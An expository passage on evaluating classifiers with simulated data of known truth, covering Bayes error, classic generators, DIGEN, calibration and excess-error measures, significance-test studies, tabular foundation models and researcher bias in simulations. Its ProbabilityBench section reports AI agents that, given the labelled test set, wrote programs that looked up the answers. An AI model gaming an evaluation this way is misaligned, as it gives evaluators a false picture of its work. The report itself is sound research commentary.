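The third design has the smallest standard error but is a poor basis for comparing the methods, since the difference for that one training set may easily be 2 points away from the average. Larger test sets don't improve the estimate of the average much either, because most of the variation comes from training. They matter more for evaluating a single classifier or comparing it with the Bayes error. In one of John and Langley's experiments, a classifier appeared to beat the Bayes error of 1.86%, which is impossible. They had used only 1,000 test cases, and at that error rate the standard error is about 0.4 points. Generators as simple as the two above need no test set, because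 a formula gives the exact error rate of any cut-off.

### Classical generators

Some data generators have stayed in use for decades. Breiman (1998), in *Arcing Classifiers*, used four of them to find out why a vote among many decision trees is more accurate than one tree. This required many new training sets and, for comparison, the best possible classifier, neither of which can be obtained from real data. Breiman grew a tree on each of 100 training sets of 300 cases.

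| Generator | Data | Best boundary | Bayes error | Error of one tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 3 classes, 21 features; each case mixes two of three triangular waves and adds noise | Curved | 13.2% | 29.0% |
| Twonorm | 2 classes, 20 features; equal spreads, different means | A slanted plane | 2.3% | 22.1% |
| Threenorm | 2 classes, 20 features; one class consists of two separate clusters | Two slanted planes joined together | 10.5% | 32.8% |
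| Ringnorm | 2 classes, 20 features; one class has twice the standard deviation of the other | A sphere | 1.3% | 21.4% |

A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so it divides the space into boxes, which fit slanted planes and spheres badly. The trees were still nearly right on average. Most of their excess error came from how much they changed between training sets, and voting reduces that kind of error.

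Twonorm is Generator 1 spread over 20 features. Along the line through the two means, the classes are N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), so linear discriminant analysis should be close to ideal, and Breiman measured its error rate at 2.8%. Threenorm breaks the method's assumptions. Even with unlimited training data, linear discriminant analysis would misclassify 15.9% of cases, about 5 points more than the best possible classifier. With 300 training cases, Breiman measured its error rate at 17.4%, much lower than a single tree's and slightly lower than the 18.8% for 50 trees combined by boosting. The wrong assumption added less error than the instability of the trees did, but that may no longer be true with 30,000 cases.

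Sources give different Bayes errors for these generators. For waveform, an earlier book by Breiman and others gave 14%. *Support Vector Machines with Applications*, a review from 2006, reports an average error rate of 14.7% over 1,000 simulations for a support vector machine. The excess is 0.7 points if the Bayes error is 14% and 1.5 points if it is 13.2%. For ringnorm, *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) gives 1.7%, while a direct calculation from Breiman's printed definition gives about 1.5%. Such differences hardly matter for a tree with an error rate of 21%, but a classifier at 2.0% has an excess of 0.3 points if the Bayes error is 1.7% and 0.7 points if it is 1.3%. Researchers do better to calculate the Bayes error for the exact generator they run. The 2026 paper also takes its three generators from OpenML as stored files of 5,000 to 7,400 cases, which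 can't supply fresh training sets.

The MONK's problems test whether a method can learn a logical rule. *The MONK's Problems* (Thrun, Bala and colleagues, 1991) describes imaginary robots by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour, which allow 432 different robots. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. In the second, it belongs if exactly two of its six features have their first listed value. This rule is awkward for methods that look at features one by one, because no feature is very informative alone. The third has another either-or rule, but about 5% of the training labels are wrong. The training sets contain 124, 169 and 122 robots, and the test set is all 432.

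| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 (decision tree) | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| Neural network | 100% | 100% | 93.1% |
| Neural network with a penalty on large weights | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| AQ17-DCI (rule learner) | 100% | 100% | 94.2% |

The known rules make these accuracies easy to interpret. In the second problem, 290 of the 432 robots are outside the class, so always answering "no" is right 67.1% of the time, and the decision tree had learned almost nothing. AQ17-DCI solved that problem by constructing a new feature that counts how many of a robot's features have their first value, which is what the rule depends on. The penalty on large weights, which keeps a network from fitting the training data too closely, helped only where some training labels were wrong.

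Advocates of each method, often its inventors, ran it themselves, so Thrun and colleagues considered the comparison less biased than one run by a single advocate. Testing on every possible robot also eliminates test-sampling error. But each problem has a single fixed training set, so a gap of a few points between two methods could reverse with a different training sample of 124 robots.

### DIGEN

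People designed all of these generators by hand, but Orzechowski and Moore used a computer search to find the 40 mathematical functions in DIGEN, their 2021 collection. Each function comes with a ready-made dataset of 1,000 cases. Each case has ten features, drawn from a standard normal distribution without regard to class. The function turns these features into a single number, and the program sorts the cases by that number and splits them into two classes of equal size.

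As described, this procedure adds no randomness to the labels. Someone who knew the function could classify almost every case correctly, so the Bayes error is close to zero and all the difficulty comes from the shape of the function. A low score on DIGEN therefore means that a method failed to find a pattern that was there. Unlike the third MONK's problem, DIGEN doesn't test how well a method works with noisy labels.

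The search ran "duels" between pairs of methods, drawn from eight: logistic regression, decision trees, random forests, nearest neighbours, support vector machines and three versions of gradient-boosted trees. In each duel, the program altered the function to make one method score a high AUC and the other a low one, while spreading out the scores of the remaining six. It considered hundreds of thousands of combinations of mathematical operations and used millions of hours of computing time. Orzechowski and Moore then kept 40 functions that ranked the methods as differently as possible. Each method had 200 attempts at tuning, so default settings don't explain the differences in their scores.

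No method came first on all 40 datasets, but the search was designed to produce that result, so it is not evidence that the methods are equally good on real problems. The duels were meant to promote weaker methods against stronger ones, because newer methods tend to win on ordinary collections and a developer learns little from another win. Suppose A beats B on 95% of all the functions a search could reach. B would still win on about 5,000 of every 100,000 functions, so a search for 20 wins for each method would easily find them. The final collection would show a 20–20 tie, just as it would if A's share were 60%.

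DIGEN is more useful to someone who wants to know where a method fails. If a new method does badly on one of the functions, its developer can read the formula, simplify it step by step, and find the part that causes the trouble. The developer can also draw new datasets from the same function, which matters because a search through so many candidates will pick up some that favoured a method by luck. Orzechowski and Moore ran the methods on 100 fresh datasets per function and found that a method sometimes lost on one random seed although it clearly won on the vast majority of the others.

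How often users meet such a weakness depends on how common similar patterns are in their data. Orzechowski and Moore acknowledge that it may be impossible to know whether simulated patterns resemble real ones. A developer can establish by simulation that boosted trees fail on one function, but a hospital choosing a method would still have to find out whether its patients' records contain anything like that function.

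## What can be measured when the truth is known

Friedrich and Friede claim that the same measures of classification are available on real and simulated data. This is true of the measures in their table, but not of excess error. The table lists accuracy, calibration (whether predicted probabilities match how often the class occurs) and discrimination (how well the classifier ranks cases, as measured by AUC). For other tasks, they list measures that only a simulation can provide, such as the bias of an estimate or how reliably a method selects the relevant variables.

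A predicted probability is an estimate, and most learning methods select or weight features, so measures of estimation error and feature selection apply to classifiers too. Real labels can't show the error in each predicted probability, or whether a method has found the features that determine the class.

### Excess error

Let p(x) be the true probability of class 1 for a case with features x. Choosing the less likely label for that case raises the chance of a mistake by |2p(x) − 1|. For kind C in the four-kind population, p is 0.4, so label 1 is wrong 60% of the time and label 0 is wrong 40% of the time, a difference of 0.2. The excess error averages these amounts over the population:

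excess error = E[ |2p(X) − 1| × 1{the classifier chooses the less likely label} ]

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. With more than two classes, the amount for each case is the highest true class probability minus the true probability of the class the classifier chose. *Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* (2026) uses this version in a three-class simulation.

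Because the formula contains no labels, using it removes most of the noise from a test. Suppose a classifier mislabels only kind C, and a researcher tests it on 1,000 cases. Counting mistakes and subtracting the known Bayes error gives an excess of about 5 points, with a standard error of 1.4 points. Averaging the formula over the same cases also gives 5 points, but with a standard error of 0.3. Counting mistakes would require about 28,000 labelled cases to be as precise. The formula's result also can't be negative, so no classifier can appear to beat the Bayes error, as one did in John and Langley's experiment.

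*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three artificial worlds with exact class probabilities. It describes each case in a short memo so that language models can be tested as well as logistic regression. In the peer-review world, a paper is accepted if it has no serious validity flaw and its score, based on eight qualities plus a hidden random adjustment, reaches a threshold. Another world is simple enough to check by hand. A program files reports under identifiers made of random letters, and in half of the identifiers it secretly writes a confidential letter at a fixed position. An auditor knows only that the confidential letter is one of a certain eight. Out of 52 reports, 26 on average contain the secret, and all of these show one of the eight letters at that position. On average, 8 of the other 26 do so by chance. The true probability that a matching report contains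 the secret is therefore 26/34, or 0.765.

Dai and colleagues let AI agents see the labelled test set while writing a prediction program. The agents could get every test label right, which is better than the best possible classifier can expect to do, and their programs often looked up the answers. The agents' average accuracy, when measured against the true class probabilities, was below the best achievable. On a real dataset, where the Bayes error is unknown, a perfect score might have suggested only that the problem was easy.

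Logistic regression and the agents without test access had the largest excess errors in the versions of the peer-review and credit-risk worlds with the lowest Bayes error. A low Bayes error means that the features nearly determine the class, but a method still has to learn that relationship, and here it had only 50 training cases.

### Errors in the predicted probabilities

*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) has a generator for which the error in a classifier's predicted probabilities has an exact formula. Its one feature, u, is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true probability of class 1 is σ(2u), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Compare a classifier that predicts exactly σ(2u) with one that predicts σ(4u). At u = 0.5 the true probability is 0.73, but the overconfident classifier predicts 0.88. Both favour class 1 whenever u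 is positive and rank all cases in the same order, so they have the same AUC and the same error rate, 28.3%. The overconfident classifier's probabilities are off by an average of

(ln(1 + e^4) − ln 2)/4 − (ln(1 + e^2) − ln 2)/2 = 0.114

A researcher with enough real labels could detect this overconfidence by grouping cases with similar predictions and counting how many belong to class 1. But this gives only the average gap in each group, because a single case labeled 1 could have a true probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

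The Brier score has the same limitation. If q(x) is the predicted probability, its expected value is

E[(q(X) − p(X))²] + E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]

The first term is the avoidable part of the score, and the second is what a perfect classifier would score. With real labels, we can measure only their sum. In the four-kind population, the perfect score is 0.175. Predicting the overall frequency of class 1, 0.55, for every case scores 0.2475, so 0.0725 of that score is avoidable.

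That constant prediction is perfectly calibrated, because 55% of the cases that receive it belong to class 1. Manokhin and Grønhaug encountered this problem when they compared 21 classifiers on 30 real datasets. A baseline that always predicted the class frequencies had the best average rank on their calibration index, 3.16 out of 21. They would like to add simulated datasets with known class probabilities so that they can compute the true calibration error. The constant baseline would do well on that measure too, because it really is calibrated. The avoidable part of the Brier score would reveal the baseline's errors, because it compares each prediction with the true probability for that case.

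Forensic scientists have a similar problem when they compare, for example, a recording of an offender's voice with recordings of a suspect. They report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the measurement if the voice is the suspect's, divided by its probability if the voice is someone else's in the relevant population. If the two origins were equally likely beforehand, a ratio of L means a probability of L/(1 + L) that the voice is the suspect's. With a database of recordings from known speakers, they can check whether a method tends to give higher ratios to pairs from the same speaker, but not whether a ratio of 3 should have been 1.5.

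Morrison (2015), in *Calculation of Forensic Likelihood Ratios*, simulated a population for which the true likelihood ratios are known. It has 1,000 sources (speakers, for example), whose averages vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Measurements of each source vary around that source's average with a standard deviation of about 1. Morrison computed true ratios for two suspects, with averages of 0 and 2, using 41 offender measurements for each. The competing methods received only samples of 30 measurements from each of 100 sources.

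Treating the population as exactly normal gives these values for the suspect whose average is 2:

| Offender measurement | Distance from the suspect's average | True likelihood ratio | Probability, if both origins were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.34 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.60 |

Measurements of 0 and 4 are equally far from the suspect's average, but 0 is common in the population and 4 is rare. A measurement of 4 is therefore evidence that the suspect is the source, while 0 is evidence against it. Methods that score only the distance have to give both measurements the same ratio, and Morrison found that they performed poorly. Methods whose scores also reflected how typical the measurement was could get reasonably close to the true ratios if Morrison converted the scores suitably. Testing against known matches would have been weaker, since a distance-only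 method still tends to give higher ratios to matching pairs. Morrison adds that the true ratio depends on what is measured, so an object's length and width can have different true ratios.

Dai and colleagues measure probability errors with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over cases:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The KL divergence is the avoidable part of the log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. For scale, always predicting 0.55 in the four-kind population gives a KL divergence of 0.16. Dai and colleagues compared 16 models, giving each 25 labelled examples. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in the peer-review world, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds.

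More examples did not always help. In the peer-review world, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a model built specifically for such decisions, from 0.248 to 0.203, but raised GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. The experiment had only three random seeds, and Luna's response to the examples varied a lot from seed to seed. A language model presumably also has some knowledge of real peer review, so its score without examples depends partly on how much the invented acceptance rule resembles real peer review.

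### Recovering the structure

A simulation can also show whether a method has found the right features. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) compared 12 methods for summarising a random forest as a simpler, readable model, with an ordinary decision tree as a reference. They used 11 simulated settings, each repeated 100 times, and 67 real datasets. Three of the simulated settings were classification problems, which only six of the 12 methods could handle.

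In the first classification setting, a classifier has to recognise a digit from the seven segments of an electronic display, each of which has a 10% chance of showing the wrong state. The second setting is harder because it adds 17 random features unrelated to the digit. Both have 200 training cases. The third setting has 20 features and 100 training cases. Its class depends on the exclusive-or of two features, so a classifier has to consider them together.

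Mairhöfer and colleagues measured recovery by calculating what share of the relevant features (those in the generator's formula) and what share of the irrelevant ones appeared anywhere in the fitted model. They measured prediction with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its assignments to that class that are correct.

| Setting | Best at predicting the class | Best at recovering the features |
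|---|---|---|
| Digits | CTree | MRT |
| Digits with 17 irrelevant features | CTree | inTrees |
| Exclusive-or | inTrees | inTrees and ART |

CTree, a decision tree that chooses its splits by significance tests, predicted the digits best in both versions. With irrelevant features present, inTrees, which extracts a short list of rules from the forest, recovered the relevant features best, using most of them and none of the irrelevant ones. Someone with only the F1 scores would have chosen CTree and could not have known that inTrees recovered the features better.

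The size of the model affects this measure of recovery. MRT picks the single tree in the forest that is most similar to the others. It used every relevant feature in all three settings, but it also used most of the irrelevant features where there were any. Its trees contained 25 to 76 decisions, so nearly every feature could appear, and a feature used once near the bottom of a tree counts as much as one used at the top. ART builds a new tree to represent the forest. Its trees typically contained only two to five decisions, too few to use all seven segments of a digit.

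On the 67 real datasets, Mairhöfer and colleagues had to drop the recovery measures because nobody knows which features are relevant. They could still measure how closely each summary matched the forest's predictions and use of features.

### Truth about the data and truth about the classifier

MRT did badly at avoiding irrelevant features, but its use of features was the closest to the forest's in all three classification settings. If the forest splits on irrelevant features, a faithful summary of it should include them. Whether MRT did well therefore depends on whether the goal is to learn about the data or about the forest.

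Suppose whether a patient returns to hospital depends only on feature 1: 90% of patients with it return, and 10% of those without it do. Feature 2 has no effect, but it matches feature 1 in 95% of patients, both among those with feature 1 and among those without it. A classifier that uses only feature 2 is right 86% of the time, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier. An explanation that names feature 2 is correct about this classifier but wrong about why patients return. Scoring explanations against the generator would penalise this correct explanation and reward one that named feature 1, which the classifier never used.

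Testing explanations of a classifier requires a classifier whose workings are known. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score how much each feature contributed to a prediction, pairs datasets with models that have known internal mechanisms. Researchers can therefore work out in advance what a good explanation of each model should contain. Testing explanations this way doesn't show whether the model has learned anything true about the data.

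### Testing the comparison procedures

Simulation can also test the procedures researchers use to compare methods on real data. To count a significance test's false alarms, a researcher needs two methods with exactly equal expected error rates, which nobody can guarantee on a real dataset. Such a pair is easy to invent. For example, method A could mislabel 5% of cases in one half of the population and 15% in the other half, and method B could do the reverse. Both would have an error rate of 10%, but they would tend to make different mistakes.

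In 1998, Dietterich compared five tests on simulated methods with equal error rates, so every significant difference was a false alarm. The ordinary t-test on repeated random splits produced so many false alarms that Dietterich advised never using it. The t-test on ten-fold cross-validation produced somewhat too many, while McNemar's test and the 5x2 test had acceptable rates. If Nadeau and Bengio's approximation holds exactly and the differences are normally distributed, an uncorrected t-test meant to produce false alarms 5% of the time produces them about 15% of the time with ten 90/10 splits and about 57% of the time with a hundred.

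A test also has to detect real differences, and checking this requires pairs of classifiers whose true accuracies differ by a known amount. Corani and colleagues made such pairs by generating data with two equally common classes and two yes-or-no features. One feature agrees with the class 90% of the time, and the other agrees 90% plus the desired difference. Each classifier uses only one feature, so once it has learned which value goes with which class, its true accuracy equals the percentage for that feature. With true accuracies of 90% and 92%, exactly one classifier is right on 16.4% of cases. McNemar's test on 1,000 test cases would then detect the 2-point difference only about 35% of the time, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the two classifiers are equally accurate.

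Corani and colleagues used such pairs to compare two ways of combining results from many datasets. The signed-rank test ranks the datasets by the size of the difference and checks whether one method has the larger wins. Their own hierarchical model estimates how the true difference varies between datasets, and applies their 1-point threshold for practical equivalence. These are the results with 50 datasets, from 500 repetitions:

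| True typical difference | Signed-rank test finds a difference | Hierarchical model finds practical equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5% | about 70% |
| 0.5 points | about 25% | about 40% |

The signed-rank test is right to detect a difference of half a point, since the difference exists. But with enough datasets it will almost always detect a difference, even one too small to matter in practice. The hierarchical model never found a practically important difference in either case. The conditions favoured it, because the true differences came from the kind of distribution it assumes.

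Corani and colleagues therefore added a harder test with their 54 kinds of simulated data, on which linear discriminant analysis truly beat the decision tree by an average of 2 points. In each of 200 runs, they gave the signed-rank test and the hierarchical model cross-validation results from 36 of the 54 kinds. The signed-rank test detected the linear method's advantage in 28% of runs, and the hierarchical model detected it in 27.5%. On real data, nobody could have told whether the other runs, roughly 72%, were missed differences or true ties.

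The hierarchical model also estimates the difference on each dataset by pulling the cross-validation result towards the average of all datasets. In one experiment with 50 datasets, this reduced the typical error from 1.9 points to 1.1. The true differences in that experiment were all close to either 0.5 or 2 points, so pulling the estimates together was bound to help. If the true differences had a standard deviation of 7 points, the formula would keep 93% of each result's distance from the average, and the gain would be small.

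Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence intervals for a learning method's error on 19 data-generating processes, 18 of them created for the study. They used seven learning methods, three of which they tried only with the best-performing intervals. For each kind of interval, they measured how often it contained the true value, which should be 95% of the time for a 95% interval. The true value is available when the process is known, but Roth had only a noisy score from the other half of each dataset.

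Researchers also have to say whether the true value is the error of one fitted classifier or the expected error of the method. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that people have proposed intervals without stating which one they meant. An interval that Bayle and others introduced in 2020 targets a third quantity, the average error of the classifiers trained during cross-validation. Earlier tests had checked it only against that quantity, but it also performed very well in the new benchmark. But the benchmark only covers intervals for one method at a time, and the Lasso example showed that such intervals can fail for the difference between two methods.

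Researchers who don't know the truth also have to estimate the Bayes error and calibration, and Dai and colleagues tested some of these estimates against the exact values. Two estimators of the Bayes error that use the labels of neighbouring cases often gave a range entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 cases. Such an estimate could lead someone to conclude that a classifier had almost no room for improvement when it had plenty. Removing the irrelevant features reduced the problem but did not solve it.

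Estimates of calibration error have a similar bias. When Dai and colleagues looked for the largest calibration error in any subgroup, even the true class probabilities got a positive score at every sample size, although their real error is zero. Because the measure ignores the sign of the gaps between predictions and label frequencies, chance gaps don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a researcher sorts 1,000 test cases into ten groups, the average gap will be about 0.03. *V-ECE* (2026) tests such estimators by keeping real classifiers' predictions and drawing new labels with known probabilities. The median true calibration error of its two-class classifiers was only 0.012, so noise from 1,000 labels could easily exceed it.

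### True values that are estimates

Friedrich and Friede mention that researchers sometimes can't derive the truth from their own data-generating process and have to find it by simulation. This is usually the case for error rates, because no simple formula gives the error rate of a random forest, even when the process is known.

For each of their 54 kinds of data, Corani and colleagues drew 500 training sets, trained both methods on each, and tested them on 5,000 new cases. In one example, the average difference was 9 points, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 9.5. That is precise enough to establish who wins, but not to tell whether a difference of 0.8 points is really below the 1-point threshold for practical equivalence. It is still much better than real data allow. By the Nadeau–Bengio formula, 500 runs of ten-fold cross-validation on one dataset with the same spread would give an interval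 about 7.5 times as wide. (Corani and colleagues write 3.5 times, which doesn't match the formula they cite.)

*Informative Label Missingness in Multiclass Classification Information Geometry and Excess Risk* calculates the true class probabilities for each case exactly from the generator, but estimates the excess error for the whole population by averaging over 600,000 simulated cases. It uses the same cases for every classifier, so an unusual sample tends to affect them all similarly and distorts the comparison less than the individual values. Repeating the calculation on a second sample of the same size would show how much the "true" values vary.

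## How simulated comparisons mislead

A simulation with no programming mistakes and a tiny Monte Carlo standard error can still mislead people about which method to use. The generator may suit one of the methods. The researcher may have adjusted the study until a favoured method won. Or the simulated data may contain a clue to the right answer that real data would lack.

### Generators that suit one method

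People who invent a method usually have some weakness of the existing methods in mind, so they tend to simulate data in which that weakness matters. In *A scoping methodological review of simulation studies comparing statistical and machine learning*, Smith, Sweeting and colleagues (2022) found ten simulation studies from 2000 to 2020 that compared statistical and machine-learning methods for predicting when a medical event, such as a death, will happen. In six of them, the researchers tested a method they had developed themselves, and they almost always reported that it did at least as well as its competitors.

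The usual statistical competitor was the Cox model, which in its basic form assumes that a feature such as smoking multiplies a patient's risk by the same factor at all times. Nine of the ten studies included the basic model, and in all nine it did at least as well as every other method when the generator satisfied this assumption. Five studies also used generators that violated the assumption, and on those data other methods beat the Cox model on at least one measure. None of these five studies extended the Cox model to let a feature's effect change over time, although a careful statistician might have done so for such data.

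Readers can often detect this problem by comparing the formula that generated the data with each method's assumptions. If the formula breaks an assumption of the losing method, they can ask whether a standard extension of that method would have performed as well as the winner.

### Six methods, each with its own generator

Giving each method its own data generator is one way to avoid favouring a single method. Austin, Harrell and Steyerberg (2021), in *Predictive performance of machine and statistical learning methods*, did this with records of patients in Ontario hospitals. They trained on 9,484 heart-attack patients from 1999–2001 and tested on 7,000 from 2004–2005, with similar numbers of heart-failure patients. The methods predicted death within 30 days from 33 features for heart attacks and 28 for heart failure.

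They compared logistic regression, two versions of it that penalise large coefficients (the lasso and ridge regression), boosted trees, random forests and bagged trees. Bagging grows each tree on a random resample of the patients and averages the trees' predictions. Random forests do the same but consider only a random selection of features at each split.

To make the random-forest generator, for example, Austin and colleagues trained a random forest on the earlier patients' real outcomes. The forest gave each patient, earlier or later, a probability of death, and they used that probability to simulate whether the patient died. All six methods then trained on the earlier patients' simulated outcomes and predicted the later patients' simulated outcomes. They ran 1,000 repetitions for each of the six generators.

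The table lists the methods that tended to do best. Calibration here means the average gap between the predicted probabilities and a smoothed curve of how often patients died.

| Generator | Highest AUC | Lowest Brier score | Best calibration, heart attack | Best calibration, heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Logistic regression | Lasso, logistic regression | Boosted trees, lasso, logistic regression |
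| Lasso | All three regressions | All three regressions | Lasso, logistic regression | Boosted trees, lasso, logistic regression |
| Ridge regression | All three regressions | All three regressions | Lasso, logistic regression | Boosted trees, lasso, logistic regression |
| Boosted trees | Boosted trees, logistic regression* | Boosted trees, logistic regression | Logistic regression | Boosted trees, logistic regression |
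| Random forests | Boosted trees, logistic regression* | Random forests | Random forests | Lasso, ridge regression |
| Bagged trees | Boosted trees, logistic regression* | Random forests | Random forests | Lasso, ridge regression |

(*For heart failure, random forests were also among the best.)

Most methods did well on their own generator, as expected. Random forests had the lowest Brier score on their own generator and on that of the closely related bagged trees, but on none of the others. Logistic regression had one of the highest AUCs under all six generators. Its results on the tree-based generators are more convincing, because those generators should have favoured other methods. Austin and colleagues had also used a standard extension of logistic regression that allows curved effects for features such as age. The studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed did not extend the Cox model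 in a comparable way.

Bagged trees had the lowest AUC under all six generators for heart attacks and under four of the six for heart failure, and they were not the best method under any generator. Smith and colleagues comment that in this design every method should be best under at least one. But a method that can represent the truth can still estimate it badly from a limited number of patients. Austin and colleagues suggest that a few strong features made the bagged trees too similar to one another, in which case averaging them would remove less of the error.

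### Whether crossing solves the problem

Testing every method on data from every generator keeps one method from being the only one whose assumptions match the data. But the overall result still depends on which generators are included, and three of these six are forms of logistic regression.

The set also leaves out any pattern that all six methods miss, because a generator made from a fitted classifier contains only the patterns that classifier found. For example, the risk of death might depend on a combination of blood tests in a way that none of the six methods can detect in 9,000 patients. None of the generators would then contain that relationship, so the study couldn't show which method would learn it from 100,000 patients.

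Crossing therefore replaces one assumption about the data with six. This is an improvement because a result that holds under all six is less likely to come from the choice of generator. Where the results differ, as they do for random forests, someone still has to judge which generator produces data most like those of real patients.

A follow-up study shows another limit. In *Empirical analyses and simulations showed that different machine and statistical learning methods*, Austin, Harrell and colleagues (2022) used the same design to predict patients' blood pressure when they left hospital. Blood pressure is a number, so the task is regression, not classification. They replaced bagged trees with neural networks, and logistic regression with ordinary linear regression.

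On the real outcomes, boosted trees explained the most variation for heart-attack patients (17%) and random forests for heart-failure patients (23.7%). All the other methods except neural networks were within 1.5 percentage points of the best in each group, so the difference in which method did best may mean little. Neural networks were clearly worse on the real data and also came last on data from all six generators, including the neural-network generator.

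The neural-network generator had one hidden layer of five or six units, and the networks trained on its data had the same form. They could have represented the true relationship exactly, so their poor results must come from training. Their errors also varied a lot between repetitions, which suggests that the training was unreliable. Austin and colleagues used what they call a "default implementation", so their result applies only to that implementation. No choice of generators can correct for a badly configured method.

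### Classifiers pretrained on simulated data

The tabular foundation models described earlier are a special case, because many of them learned to classify from simulated datasets. The best-known series is TabPFN, from Prior Labs. Its first version took up to 1,000 training rows, while the current one, which *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced in September, takes up to a million.

Developers of such a model first write a generator that produces whole datasets, each from a different random data-generating process. According to *TabClustPFN* (2026), TabPFN's training used about 130 million datasets from structural causal models, which are sets of equations that compute each variable from its causes plus noise. The network sees part of each dataset with labels and has to predict the rest. Training rewards it for predictions close to

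p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

where D is the labelled data, π is a possible data-generating process, and p(π | D) is how probable that process is given D. In words, the network learns to average over all the processes its training generator could have used, giving more weight to those that fit the data. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore describes the model's uncertainty as closely tied to the generator its developers designed.

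No method can have a lower expected log loss than this formula, averaged over datasets from that generator. A well-trained model has to win when a researcher tests it on data from the same generator, and the win provides no evidence about real data.

For example, suppose a generator gives each kind of case a true probability of class 1 of either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. If the training data contain one case of some kind, with label 1, there is a 90% chance that the kind's true probability is 0.9. The best prediction for the next case of that kind is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a network pretrained on this generator would learn to predict it. A more cautious method might add one imaginary case of each class and predict 2/3. Now suppose the test generator uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead.

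| Method | Log loss, same generator | Log loss, different generator |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Cautious | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The pretrained method wins on the generator it knows and does worse than guessing on the other.

An independent researcher's generator will differ from the training generator but may have a lot in common with it, because random structural causal models are a natural choice for both. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that another model, Mitra, was trained on a mixture of causal models and tree ensembles. A crossed design with tree-based generators, like the one for the Ontario patients, might therefore give Mitra an unintended advantage. Testers can look for such overlap if the developers publish their generator, as Qu, Holzmüller and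 colleagues (2026) did in *TabICLv2*, but there is no agreed way to judge how much overlap is too much.

The generator is now an important part of these methods. Zhang, Maddix Robinson and colleagues (2025) write in *Mitra* that attention has shifted from designing the network to designing the synthetic datasets. In *Mitra-v2*, Kong (2026) credits a wider mix of synthetic data for the new version's lead among single models on TabArena's real datasets.

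Training on simulated data is an advantage when models are tested on real data, because a large language model may have read about the outcomes it has to predict. Huang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models in Financial Predictions*, compared a large language model with a model pretrained on synthetic tables at predicting changes in companies' earnings. The table model was more accurate, and it could not have memorised what happened to the companies.

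Prior Labs reports that the TabPFN-3.5 family ranks first among 89 methods on TabArena. On BeyondArena, which has harder splits, conventionally trained neural networks still did best on large tables and on data split by time or group. These tests aren't circular in the same way, but their results can still influence the training generator. *TabPFN-3.5* cites BeyondArena as evidence of earlier models' weaknesses, including on grouped data and tables with many features. Prior Labs then adjusted the training generator towards such data and tested the new model on the same benchmark. The improvement may well be real, but it would be more convincing on datasets that nobody consulted while designing the generator.

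### A made-up method that appears to win

The second failure comes from the researcher's choices and can happen even with an ordinary generator. To show how, Pawel and colleagues invented a method called AINET and then made it look better than established ones. AINET is a variant of the elastic net, a regression that penalises large coefficients. It first trains a random forest to measure each feature's importance, then penalises the more important features less. They expected no improvement from this, although the idea sounds sensible.

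The penalty formula may explain why. The tested version of AINET multiplies each feature's penalty by 1 minus that feature's share of the total importance. With 20 equally important features, every multiplier is 0.95. If one feature has 30% of the importance and the other 19 share the rest equally, the multipliers are 0.70 and about 0.96. The penalties hardly differ between features unless one dominates, so AINET is almost the same method as the elastic net.

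They wrote a protocol before running the main study. The generator drew correlated features from a normal distribution and labels from a logistic regression model. The protocol varied four properties:

- the number of training cases, from 100 to 5,000
- the share of cases in class 1, from 1% to 10%
- the correlation between features, from 0 to 0.95
- the number of class 1 cases per feature, from 0.5 to 20

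Of the 192 combinations, 128 had between 2 and 100 features and were kept as scenarios. The main measure was the Brier score on 10,000 test cases. A pilot run indicated that 2,000 repetitions would reduce the score's Monte Carlo standard error to 0.0001.

The planned study found that AINET and the elastic net performed almost identically. Plain logistic regression beat AINET in most scenarios, as expected, since a logistic model had generated the labels. AINET did better than logistic regression only in some small samples with few class 1 cases per feature. AINET beat random forests in most scenarios and the adaptive elastic net in almost all of them. Reported honestly, these results would have shown that AINET did not improve on the elastic net.

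Pawel and colleagues then changed the study in three steps:

1. They changed the generator so that only a few features mattered and one effect was curved. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few class 1 cases per feature.
2. They removed the elastic net, which was still about as good as AINET. A paper could justify this by saying that the remaining competitors already covered a less flexible method, a more flexible one and a similar one.
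3. They reported only the scenarios with few class 1 cases per feature. A paper could say that AINET was designed for such data, or that the journal wanted a short article.

In the remaining results, the new method beat or matched its established competitors. None of the numbers were false, and each step had an excuse that a reviewer might accept. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do such things with bad intentions. Someone who believes in a method can easily decide that the scenarios where it loses are unrealistic.

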